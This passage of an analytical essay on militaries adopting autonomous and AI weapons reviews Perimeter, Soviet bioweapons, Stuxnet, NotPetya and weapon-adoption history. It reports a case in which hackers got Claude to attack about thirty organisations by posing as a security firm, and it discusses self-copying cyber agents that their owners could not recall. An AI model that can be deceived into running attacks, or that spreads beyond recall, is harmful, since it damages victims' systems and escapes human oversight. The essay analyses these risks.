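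In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) questions whether an AI able to improve itself would do so, since it would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own improved successor, much as humans do. Turchin and Denkenberger had noticed the same difficulty, since a "parent" AI would have to keep control of a more intelligent "child", but they expected rivalry to push the AI to improve itself anyway. The answer depends on whether rivals or successors are the greater danger to such an AI, and nobody has a good way to test that yet. This argument is about what a powerful AI might do later, and it offers little evidence about what a defence ministry would order.

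### What commanders want

The case against a military building such an AI is that a commander should want a weapon that obeys, spares his own side and can be recalled. Governments fight to get something, and they need to stop once they have it or can no longer get it. An enemy has no reason to surrender if the weapon will keep killing him afterwards, so a weapon nobody can stop is nearly useless as a threat. The commander's own soldiers may have to enter the ground it attacks. Orders also change when a ceasefire begins, an allied unit gets lost or the original intelligence turns out to be wrong.

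*The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), written for military readers on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives another reason for restraint. Attackers have the advantage over defenders in computer security, so AI weapons will run on insecure machines. Weapons of one type share the same software, and an enemy who takes over one drone may be able to take over all of them. Eckersley concluded that restraint could serve the strategic interests of major powers as well as humanitarian ones. The risk is especially serious for a weapon designed to ignore recall, because its owners would have no way to stop it once an enemy had taken it over.

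This is a good argument, but commanders already give up some control. A recall order needs a radio link, and an enemy can jam the link or forge the order. Ukrainian units that use terminal guidance can accept losing the link because the drone can't fly far and its battery will soon run out. An army that gives up recall usually relies on limits like these instead, and the case for giving it up is much weaker for weapons without them.

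It also assumes that the commander expects to survive. A government that faces annihilation may want retaliation to be certain even if everyone who could order it is dead. In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn described a hypothetical "doomsday machine" that would destroy the world automatically if an enemy attacked. He thought it would frighten an enemy very effectively but rejected it because nobody could control it.

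The argument also doesn't cover harm to bystanders, because a commander who wants to spare his own side may not care what happens to a neutral country's hospitals. Several weapons that were hard to control show how much these exceptions matter, although none of them used AI in the modern sense.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, and then greatly expanded its secret work on them. From the mid-1970s, much of this work went on inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. Plague and smallpox spread from person to person, so nobody could have recalled an attack with them or confined it to a chosen area.

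In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had admitted that the military was responsible. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for more than a decade after the accident.

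The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence that a military will build something whose hostility is nearly unlimited. Deterrence can't explain the programme, because a government can't threaten anyone with a weapon it hides. Soviet leaders seem to have believed that the United States had secretly kept its own biological weapons after renouncing them in 1969, and secrecy on both sides left them little reason to change their minds. Secrecy also meant that nobody outside the programme could ask whether it made military sense. Historians still know little about how the generals planned to use the weapons.

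Even so, the planners seem to have considered the danger to their own side. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that they reserved contagious diseases for distant targets, such as American cities. An ocean is a poor barrier against smallpox, but the choice suggests that they wanted some protection. They were willing to own a weapon that nobody could stop once it was in use, but they still had humans decide whether to release it.

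### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union later had an unusually strong reason to let a weapon start by itself, because waiting to be certain of an attack looked dangerous. Korobushin said satellites would detect an American nuclear launch about 30 minutes before impact, but radar could not confirm it until about 14 minutes before. A Soviet launch order then took 13 seconds to reach every site. The leaders would have had little more than ten minutes to decide whether to fire on a warning that might be false. Viktor Surikov, who had spent over 30 years working on missile systems, told the same interviewer that knowledgeable leaders did not trust Soviet forces to respond effectively after a first strike.

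Perimeter came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. It let Soviet leaders wait before retaliating, because if an attack destroyed the country's command centres, special rockets would take off and transmit launch orders to any missiles that had survived.

The men who worked on it disagree about how automatic it was. In December 1992 Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the automatic system existed, and that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the rockets without anyone pushing a button. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said that the system was not on and that the military would activate it only in a crisis. In September 1993 Surikov said that he and his staff had designed such a trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. The head of his institute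 and the Communist Party secretary for military industry had approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then apparently chief of the general staff, rejected it, and it "was never realized". Surikov said that Akhromeev acted on Korobushin's advice.

One of them may have been wrong, or they may have been describing different versions. A later account, Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), falls between the two. It drew on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build the system. In this account, a senior official first had to switch Perimeter on. If its sensors then showed nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the general staff were dead, the system passed the authority to launch to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who would decide whether to launch.

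RAND, the American research institute, has listed a false indication of attack from this system as one of three routes to accidental nuclear war, and described the system as able to launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That description fits both versions, including the one that relies on a few officers in a bunker. A crew that had lost contact with Moscow and knew that the machine had detected nuclear explosions might not have been much of a safeguard. Still, one of the officers could have refused to launch, and the fully automatic version would have removed that possibility.

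Neither interview gives Akhromeev's reasons for keeping people involved, though the most obvious is fear of a false trigger. Soviet commanders did worry about losing control of their missiles, since Korobushin said that they planned to blow up their own silos if conventional forces were about to overrun them. They also knew that a human might hesitate. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when asked to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Such hesitation could prevent a launch on a false alarm, but it could also prevent retaliation for a real attack.

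The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which seems to defeat its purpose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a character makes this complaint. In an extract published in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson accepts that the Soviets were secretive by habit and feared that the Americans might disable the system. But he thinks the more interesting reason is that they built it "to deter themselves". A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning and had an argument against any general who wanted to fire at once. This explanation was given many years later and makes the people who gave it look good, but it explains why the system was useful even though the enemy had not heard of it.

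Perimeter supports the claim that commanders want control, but it came close to having a fully automatic trigger. Two officials had approved one before a marshal refused it, and with a different adviser he might have approved it too.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Computer code that copies itself from machine to machine can also be hard to recall, because its makers may not know where all the copies are.

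Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. Most of them attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it. The code damaged an estimated 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by making them spin at the wrong speeds. It also spread well beyond the plant. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Almost none suffered deliberate damage, because the code did nothing destructive unless it found the specific equipment used at Natanz. Its makers also programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012.

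Stuxnet's makers could not recall it, but they had tried to limit the harm it would do. They did this partly for legal reasons and partly because damage elsewhere would have exposed the operation sooner. Secrecy made them more careful about bystanders, whereas in the Soviet biological weapons programme it protected careless people from criticism. Because the operation was secret, Stuxnet could delay Iran's uranium enrichment but could not openly deter Iran from continuing it.

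NotPetya was far less targeted. On 27 June 2017 it spread through an update to a widely used Ukrainian accounting program and made the data on infected computers unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread from companies' Ukrainian offices to their networks abroad, and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, reported an attack on the same day. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Moscow denies responsibility.

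An agency can lose control of a cyber weapon without ever using it. NotPetya used a hacking tool that the American National Security Agency had developed and lost, and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published. So did WannaCry, another self-spreading program from 2017, which the American government attributes to North Korea. Neither program could adapt to what it found, but *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) puts their combined damage at more than $14 billion.

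If the attribution is right, NotPetya is the strongest evidence against the view that commanders insist on control. A military service released code that destroyed data wherever it spread, with no practical way to call it back. The attack does seem to have been aimed at Ukraine, since it began there and mostly hit that country. It is still unclear whether the officers wanted the damage abroad as a warning to foreign companies or simply didn't care about it. Either way, they could expect few consequences, because the code killed nobody directly, most of the victims were foreign, and the false ransom demand helped disguise who was responsible. Commanders' wish to protect their own side restrains them only when their own side has something to lose.

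### AI agents in cyber operations

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude as an agent to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The company said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. By its account, the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in for a handful of important decisions. The hackers deceived the model by posing as a security firm running legitimate tests. They succeeded in a few cases, and some of the information the model reported as valuable was useless or already public.

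Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check these figures. Even if the figures are right, the campaign was espionage, and its operators wanted an agent that followed instructions. The agent was hostile because they ordered it to be, though a human made decisions less often than before.

State hackers had used AI in smaller ways for some time. Dubber and Lazar cite reports from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units used language models to process stolen email, translate documents and map networks. Google had seen Chinese and Iranian hackers ask its model Gemini for technical help and use the answers in live intrusions. In February 2026 Google reported that a Chinese state-linked group had tried to use Gemini to automate part of its planning against American targets. None of these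 cases involved a state sending an AI agent to cause destruction on its own.

However, the public record is badly skewed. American AI companies can monitor how customers use their models, and they publish some of the misuse they find. They can't see what a state does with its own model or with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Their reports therefore mostly cover foreign hackers who use American products, and include almost nothing about American, Israeli or British agencies, or the more careful Chinese and Russian ones.

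Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence in mid-2025 that any state had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent. They thought existing tools could handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which the agent decides what to do with its access. They still expect states to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water systems, because threatening to disrupt civilian life is a powerful means of coercion. They also suggest that a state could use one as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed the state's leaders or cut it off from the internet. This might appeal most to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons.

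Their comparison with Perimeter raises a problem, because a dead hand deters only enemies who believe in it, and a government can't prove that it has hidden a cyber weapon in a foreign power grid without helping the enemy find it. Dubber and Lazar make a similar point about why a ban would be hard to verify, since a state that discloses the flaws it exploits makes them useless. Access to a network can also disappear with the next software update, whereas a missile in a silo still works after ten years. A cyber dead hand would therefore need constant renewal, either by people or by an agent working alone inside foreign networks, in peacetime, for years.

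Such an agent would lack most of the limits that make other weapons tolerable. Dubber and Lazar point out that a drone that escapes control soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, so its loss is closer to an industrial accident than to a catastrophe. An agent that copied itself across many computers would need only computing power, and its owners could not be sure they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar accept that running a large model across scattered machines would be slow and unreliable, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years. They also reject the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work unsupervised, arguing that network traffic follows published rules and is therefore much easier for software to interpret than a battlefield.

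Hostile military AI could probably be dangerous without being superintelligent, but calling its development inevitable is too confident. Any government that depends on the internet has reasons to fear a weapon that spreads through it, and Stuxnet shows that a state can build limits into its code. But the features that keep defenders from removing an agent, such as spare copies and the ability to work without instructions, also make it harder for its owners to recall. A military that wants an agent to be very difficult to remove, for ordinary reasons, could therefore end up with one that is hostile without limits.

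## How have armed forces adopted new weapons in the past?

Armed forces have sometimes used a new weapon within months of deciding to build it. More often, a major weapon takes about ten years to reach its first unit, and many never do. How fast adoption seems also depends on when one starts counting, because several weapons known for their rapid adoption were based on ideas that officers had ignored for decades.

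### Three theories of military change

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen studies Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He assumes that armed services, like other large organisations, dislike uncertainty and prefer to get better at what they already do. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* summarises his finding as top-down change driven mainly by civilian leaders. Civilians step in when a foreign threat frightens them. Since they know little about tactics, they rely on "mavericks", officers with unusual ideas who are willing to work with politicians. In 1937, for example, British ministers alarmed by German rearmament made the Royal Air Force spend more on fighters, although its leaders preferred bombers. If Posen is right, services change little until a threat grows, then change suddenly under outside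 pressure.

Stephen Rosen gives civilians a much smaller role. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argues that major peacetime change comes from respected senior officers who form a new "theory of victory", an account of how their service will win the next war. They then open promotion to younger officers who practise the new way of fighting, so on this theory peacetime change takes about as long as an officer's career. The American navy did this with aircraft carriers. Admiral William Moffett ran its aviation bureau from 1921, and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for aviators, so a young officer could fly and still hope to become an admiral.

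Small Wars Journal calls Rosen's theory "bottom-up", which is misleading because junior officers in his account depend on patrons at the top of their own service. Soldiers at the front do sometimes change how a weapon is used on their own. German crews fired 88 mm anti-aircraft guns at tanks in the Spanish Civil War. A German army review in 1937 judged the gun unsuitable for that job, but crews used it against tanks throughout the Second World War. Ukrainian units that modify their own drones are doing something similar, but neither Posen nor Rosen says much about such cases.

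Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that whether a state adopts a proven innovation depends on whether it has enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations as needed. He calls this adoption capacity. A state that can't afford an innovation may look for an ally that has it. One that can afford it but can't reorganise may end up with expensive equipment and little extra strength. Horowitz tests the theory on aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism.

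Brazil had the money for modern warships but lacked the organisation to run them well. It ordered two of the most powerful battleships in the world from British yards, and the first entered service in 1910, before France, Italy or Russia had a comparable ship. That November the crews mutinied, mainly over flogging. The officers had bought modern ships without modernising how they ran the fleet. RAND has made a similar point about many modern militaries, which can buy advanced technology but lack the capacity to absorb it.

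### HMS Dreadnought

In 1903 the Italian naval engineer Vittorio Cuniberti proposed, in a British naval annual, a fast battleship armed almost entirely with the largest guns. American and Japanese designers were working on similar ships. Admiral John Fisher, who became the professional head of the British navy in October 1904, pushed for Britain to build one first and assembled a committee that approved the design. Opponents, including William White, who had designed much of the existing fleet, objected that the new ship would throw away Britain's large lead in older battleships. Fisher's side replied that another navy would build one anyway.

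Workers at Portsmouth laid the keel of HMS *Dreadnought* in October 1905, and the ship began its trials a year later. Fisher had stockpiled steel and taken gun turrets ordered for two other battleships. The ship joined the fleet in December 1906, just under two years after the committee first met.

The navy saved time partly by not waiting for trial results. It had tried steam turbines only in smaller vessels, but it put them in *Dreadnought* and began building more large turbine ships before *Dreadnought* left on its long trial cruise in January 1907. The turbines worked very well, but the designers put the foremast, where officers watched where shells landed, behind a funnel whose hot smoke could make the post unusable.

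### Poison gas in 1915

In 1899, Germany and other states agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Late in 1914, the chemist Fritz Haber, who directed a research institute in Berlin, proposed releasing chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, from cylinders and letting the wind carry it into enemy trenches. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German general staff, wanted to break the stalemate on the Western Front and supported the proposal.

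Several German commanders objected. Some thought the weapon dishonourable, and Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria warned that the enemy would copy it, which would put Germany at a disadvantage because the wind on the front usually blows from the west. Duke Albrecht of Württemberg agreed to try it in his sector, near Ypres. On 22 April 1915, about four months after Haber's proposal, Albrecht's troops released roughly 150 tons of chlorine, and the French line broke along several kilometres.

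Haber had tested the release of chlorine from cylinders on a training ground, but the German army still treated the attack at Ypres as an experiment and kept too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap it opened. German officials argued that the 1899 Hague declaration against gas projectiles did not apply because a cylinder is not a projectile. That argument did not address the Hague rules of 1907, which also prohibited "poison or poisoned weapons". Rupprecht had correctly predicted that the enemy would use gas too, and British troops released chlorine at Loos five months later.

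### The atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and refugee physicists soon warned the British and American governments that Germany might build a bomb. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised American wartime science, won President Franklin Roosevelt's support for an American bomb project in October 1941. In September 1942 the army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, in charge of the project.

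Most early resistance to the atomic bomb came from doubt that it would work in time to affect the war. Moral objections came late in the project. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before dropping it on a city, but officials rejected the idea. American aircrew bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, just under three years after Leslie Groves took over the project.

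Groves saved time by building full-size factories before smaller plants had shown that the processes worked, and by funding several processes at once in case some failed. Scientists tested the plutonium design in New Mexico in July 1945. Three weeks later, the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a uranium bomb whose design had never been tested. Congress had approved the money for the project, though almost none of its members knew what it was for. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the project did not slow down.

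### The armed Predator

An American drone fired a guided missile in a test in 1971, but the air force lost interest after the Vietnam War. The Predator first flew in 1994 as an unarmed spy drone. General John Jumper, who had commanded American air forces in Europe during the Kosovo war of 1999, wanted drones that could strike the targets they found. In May 2000 he ordered his staff to arm the Predator.

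Government lawyers asked whether an armed Predator drone was a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union prohibited, and decided that it was not. CIA leaders hesitated over who should give the order to fire, and argued with the air force about who should pay. A crew fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator in a test in February 2001. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, another crew fired one near Kandahar.

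That same month the Pentagon's testing office, which had assessed the Predator as a surveillance aircraft, reported that it was neither operationally effective nor suitable for service. The air force kept buying it. The air force took much longer to accept the drone's pilots, and gave them a separate career field only around 2010. Rosen would expect this gap, since arming a drone is much easier than promoting its pilots.

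### Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

In the 1970s, Rhodesian and South African engineers developed trucks with V-shaped hulls, which deflect blasts from below. In February 2005, American marines in western Iraq made an urgent request for 1,169 such vehicles. Officials at Marine Corps headquarters let the request stall and added armour to the vehicles they already had. The services were also protecting money for future vehicles that they wanted more.

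In spring 2007, a few months after becoming US defence secretary, Robert Gates read a newspaper report that no marines had died in more than 300 attacks on the few mine-resistant vehicles in use. That May he made the vehicles the Pentagon's most urgent purchase. About 1,500 were in Iraq by the end of the year, and the Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000. It ordered thousands from several manufacturers before it had finished testing them, and accepted that crews and mechanics would have to cope with many different models.

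Posen's theory fits this case well. Gates, a civilian, overruled the services during a war that was going badly, with help from officers who had been making the same argument for two years. But the war alone had not been enough, because it had already lasted four years when Gates acted.

### An anti-ship missile that hunted for itself

The American navy adopted the anti-ship Tomahawk far more slowly, and this case bears more directly on autonomous weapons. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles, which showed navies what a guided anti-ship missile could do. The American navy began work on sea-launched cruise missiles in 1972, according to CSIS. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, then the navy's professional head, pushed for a long-range missile small enough to fit a standard torpedo tube, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Naval aviators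 had less reason to want it, since sinking distant ships was their job. The missile reached surface ships in 1982 and submarines in 1983, about ten years after the work began.

The crew launched the anti-ship Tomahawk missile in the general direction of a ship. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes how the missile began to weave from side to side some way short of the ship's expected position to search for it. A receiver picked up the enemy's radar signals, while the missile's own radar locked on to anything it detected. Nobody had to confirm the target after launch, so the missile nearly met the Pentagon's later definition of an autonomous weapon system, although its crew usually had a particular ship in mind.

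The navy never solved the problem of finding the right ship. A missile travelling at 560 miles an hour takes about half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles, and a ship moving at 30 knots covers 15 nautical miles in that time. If the report of the ship's position was an hour old at launch, the ship could be 45 nautical miles from the reported position when the missile arrived. Naval Gazing (2020), a blog on naval history, says that the navy cut the delay in such reports from several hours to usually less than one. It adds that the fuel used by the search pattern reduced the missile's effective range from 450 to about 250 nautical miles. The missile might also attack the first ship it found, which could easily be the wrong one.

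According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the fleet could not identify and target ships at such distances at the time. The navy retired the anti-ship version in the 1990s but kept the land-attack version, which is used against fixed targets. In 2016 it requested $434 million to start giving 245 land-attack Tomahawks an anti-ship role, according to CSIS. The navy had fielded a largely autonomous weapon in peacetime with little public argument, and gave it up mainly because the missile could not be relied on to hit the right target.

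### A cancelled autonomous munition

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small American flying munition for finding tanks and missile launchers. Work on it began in 1990, after Israel had developed the Harpy to hunt radars. The air force's research laboratory and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, pushed for its development. In an early test, an unpowered version picked out a missile launcher from an array of tank targets, Warwick reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal. In December 1998 the laboratory awarded a $32.9 million contract for a powered version, which could fly for 30 minutes and search 33 square nautical miles, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

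Lockheed Martin first tested the LOCAAS munition's whole attack process, from searching for a target to destroying it, in March 2003. It then added a satellite link so that a person could intervene. *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, an entry in a directory of American missiles, says this was because an attack nobody could interrupt was "undesirable in many tactical situations". In a later test described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the munition flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and reported its targets to an operator. Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records that the programme was eventually cancelled.

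Budgets and competing projects end far more munitions programs than principles do, so the cancellation is weak evidence that a military refused an autonomous weapon on principle. The satellite link is better evidence. The engineers had a machine that could attack by itself, and they spent more money to let a human stop it, apparently because its users wanted that choice.

### How long ordinary programmes take

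The Pentagon's largest weapon programmes are now expected to take an average of just over 12 years to get from their start to "initial operational capability", when some units have the weapon in a minimum usable form and can operate and maintain it. This figure comes from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, which together will cost more than $2.4 trillion.

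That average combines actual times with forecasts. The 43 large programmes that had reached the milestone took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take 149 months. The average leaves out six programmes that have not set a new date, most of them after long delays, so the true figure is probably higher.

GAO blames much of the delay on fixing a weapon's requirements years before engineers know what they can build. The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with several immature technologies. Some left it without anything troops could use. Three large programmes had ended or were close to ending by the time of the audit: a light tank after more than seven years, a frigate after more than five, and a control system for GPS satellites after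 more than 13 years and $7 billion.

These figures cover the most expensive American weapons, such as submarines and satellites, and leave out classified programmes. Small drones and software can take far less time. Other countries also have long delays. India, for example, began its Tejas fighter programme in 1983 and formed the first Tejas squadron in 2016.

Programme durations can also miss autonomy that is added gradually to existing weapons. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces the automation of American targeting back to the 1950s, when a computer network called SAGE helped air-defence operators to follow aircraft and later sent updates directly to weapons. The navy began a smaller version for its ships in 1956. As computers shrank, engineers automated more steps, until some weapons could carry out all of them. No single decision introduced autonomy into the force, and a military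 that upgrades its weapons this way can become much more autonomous without ever starting an autonomous weapons programme whose length an auditor could measure.

### What made the fast cases fast?

The table lists the main dates and costs. The "decision" is when someone with enough authority chose to go ahead, so those dates are partly a matter of judgment.

| Weapon | Idea available | Decision | First use or service | Time from decision | Cost at the time |
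|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS *Dreadnought* | 1903 | early 1905 | December 1906 | just under 2 years | about £1.8 million |
| Chlorine gas | by 1899 | late 1914 | April 1915 | about 4 months | no reliable figure |
| Atomic bomb | 1939 | 1942 | August 1945 | about 3 years | about $2 billion |
| Armed Predator | 1971 | May 2000 | October 2001 | 17 months | a few million dollars to arm it |
| Mine-resistant vehicles | 1970s | May 2007 | large numbers by end of 2007 | about 7 months | more than $40 billion |
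| Anti-ship Tomahawk | by 1967 | 1972 | 1982 | about 10 years | no separate figure |
| LOCAAS | 1980s | 1990 | never | cancelled | $32.9 million for one contract |

War clearly speeds up adoption, but armed forces have also adopted weapons quickly in peacetime and slowly in war. Britain built *Dreadnought* in peacetime, and the air force had armed the Predator before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Marines fighting in Iraq waited more than two years for vehicles that already existed. War also seems to make commanders more willing to skip tests and stretch rules, as Groves and Falkenhayn did.

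A visible rival mattered most for *Dreadnought* and the atomic bomb. It explains the armed Predator and the mine-resistant vehicles much less well, because al-Qaeda had no armed drones and Iraqi insurgents had no armoured trucks. The United States adopted the Predator and the vehicles because it expected them to solve problems the enemy posed. The atomic bomb also shows that a programme can continue after the rivalry that started it has ended. By 1945 the project had its own staff and factories, and the United States had a different enemy to use the bomb against.

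All five fast weapons had a powerful sponsor. Fisher, Groves and Gates stayed in their posts until their weapons were in use, and Jumper became head of the air force a month before the first Predator strike. Zumwalt retired in 1974, eight years before the anti-ship Tomahawk entered service. But President Ronald Reagan also sponsored the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles, and it never became a working defence. Historians may also call somebody a decisive sponsor partly because the project succeeded.

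Two less famous features of the quickly adopted weapons probably matter as much. Except for the atomic bomb, these weapons mostly combined parts that already worked, such as a drone with an existing missile, or an old hull design with an ordinary truck engine. GAO similarly recommends that the Pentagon use its fast route only for mature technologies, or develop immature ones separately. The weapons also required little reorganisation at first. Gunnery officers already ran the British navy, a bomber crew could drop an atomic bomb, and soldiers needed only modest training to drive a new truck. Horowitz's theory explains this pattern well. Britain and the Pentagon could both spend very large sums quickly, as long as nobody had to change how the service worked.

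Armed forces usually adopt weapons slowly in peacetime, at least large ones. It is harder to say how unusual the fast cases are, because nobody has a fair sample. Historians write mostly about weapons that changed wars, and much less about those that failed quickly or arrived too late to matter. The five fast cases here are famous because they changed wars. A better test would follow every weapon that a military seriously considered in a given year. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) suggests that such a test might find many failures, since it reports that the Pentagon's costliest programmes since 1990 have wasted billions and often failed to deliver a usable capability.

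A particular weapon can be adopted quickly even if the average is slow. The armed drone took 30 years from the idea, but only 17 months from Jumper's order. Software that lets a guided drone search for its own targets may now be about as close to use as the armed drone was when Jumper gave that order.

### Lindsay's case against easy automation

The political scientist Jon Lindsay thinks that people who expect rapid military automation pay too little attention to the conditions in which the technology is used. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (winter 2023–24), he argues that AI works well where stable institutions supply it with good data and clear goals, and that war tends to destroy both. He expects war "at machine speed" to remain a prediction that never comes true.

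Lindsay divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI has made prediction easy, by which he means filling in missing information, such as whether a picture shows a tank. It does not supply judgment, which means deciding what matters. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. As prediction gets easier, data and judgment become more valuable. A company can reorganise itself to provide them. A ride-sharing firm, for instance, has standard maps, records of millions of earlier trips and a clear idea of a successful journey. But an army faces an enemy who hides, lies and changes tactics, and its own leaders may disagree about what they are fighting for.

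In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the software for Reagan's missile shield and published his reasons. He argued that the software would have to recognise warheads and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle. It would also have to work the first time, because nobody could test it in a real nuclear war. Military software normally becomes reliable after people repair it in use. Parnas recalled programmers flying out to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

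Parnas was writing about older software, whose rules people wrote by hand. Lindsay thinks Parnas's argument also applies to machine learning. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list eight conditions under which machine learning works best, including plentiful examples, clear feedback and a task that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay argues that war meets few of them, though he concedes that commanders often tolerate errors. He adds that if AI makes war faster, it undermines the stability that AI needs.

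He expects military AI to work best on the most bureaucratic tasks, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, and on tactical tasks with a narrow, well-defined goal. He also expects it to make armies depend more on people, who will have to maintain the data, repair the systems and decide when to ignore them.

The war with Iran both supports and weakens this argument. Maven helped American staffs plan attacks on a larger scale than Lindsay's tone would suggest, but much of that planning is the kind of office work he expected AI to do well. The Minab school strike looks a lot like the failure he describes, because what one analyst had noticed never reached the main targeting database, and a better model alone would not have fixed that.

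Lindsay's claim that wars are too rare and too unlike one another to give a machine many examples to learn from is also weaker now. It remains true of wars as a whole, but not of drone strikes. The head of OCHI, a Ukrainian organisation that collects drone video, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022. An army fighting a long war can train software on last month's drone footage. The enemy can then change its camouflage, so the army needs engineers near the front to keep updating the software. Lindsay's theory predicts this need, but a rich or desperate state may be willing to meet it.

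### What changes when private firms build the technology

Private firms took part in the older cases too, but governments decided what they should provide. German chemical companies supplied the chlorine, and DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium. AI companies, by contrast, develop their most advanced models mainly for civilian customers, and defence ministries buy or adapt them. *System on System Competition in Defense Innovation*, published by the Marine Corps University, describes a broad consensus that technology with both civilian and military uses has become more important to armed forces over the past two decades, relative to traditional weapon programmes. This is partly because traditional weapons now contain so much of it.

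A ministry that buys a working model can skip much of the development that takes up the Pentagon's usual 12 years. Its rivals may be able to do the same by buying a similar model or downloading an open-weight one. In Horowitz's terms, AI lowers the financial cost of starting many military uses but doesn't make the necessary reorganisation any easier. Many armed forces are therefore likely to acquire AI quickly, but far fewer are likely to use it well.

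Suppliers also have more power than before. A company that runs its AI model on its own computers can change the model after the military has tested it, or object to a particular use, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. A firm that helped make a bomb could not later withdraw or alter it. The military can switch suppliers or insist on its own copy, but either choice takes time, and staff who have learned one model's weaknesses must then learn another's.

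Armed forces may still adopt AI before it works. Lindsay points out that contractors and officials gain directly from a new programme, while the risks spread across everyone else, and that few outsiders can judge the technical claims. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* that many American military AI projects would never be completed, and that others would enter service but see little use. It also warned that troops might adopt these systems too eagerly, without fully understanding how they can fail.

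## Why do defence programmes hurry, and what slows them?

Armed forces may field AI before it works partly because contractors profit from new programmes, but officials who don't stand to profit hurry too. Most of these officials know that untested weapons fail. They go ahead when they think that waiting will harm them more than an accident would, and several different pressures can lead them to think so.

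### Fear of a rival's lead

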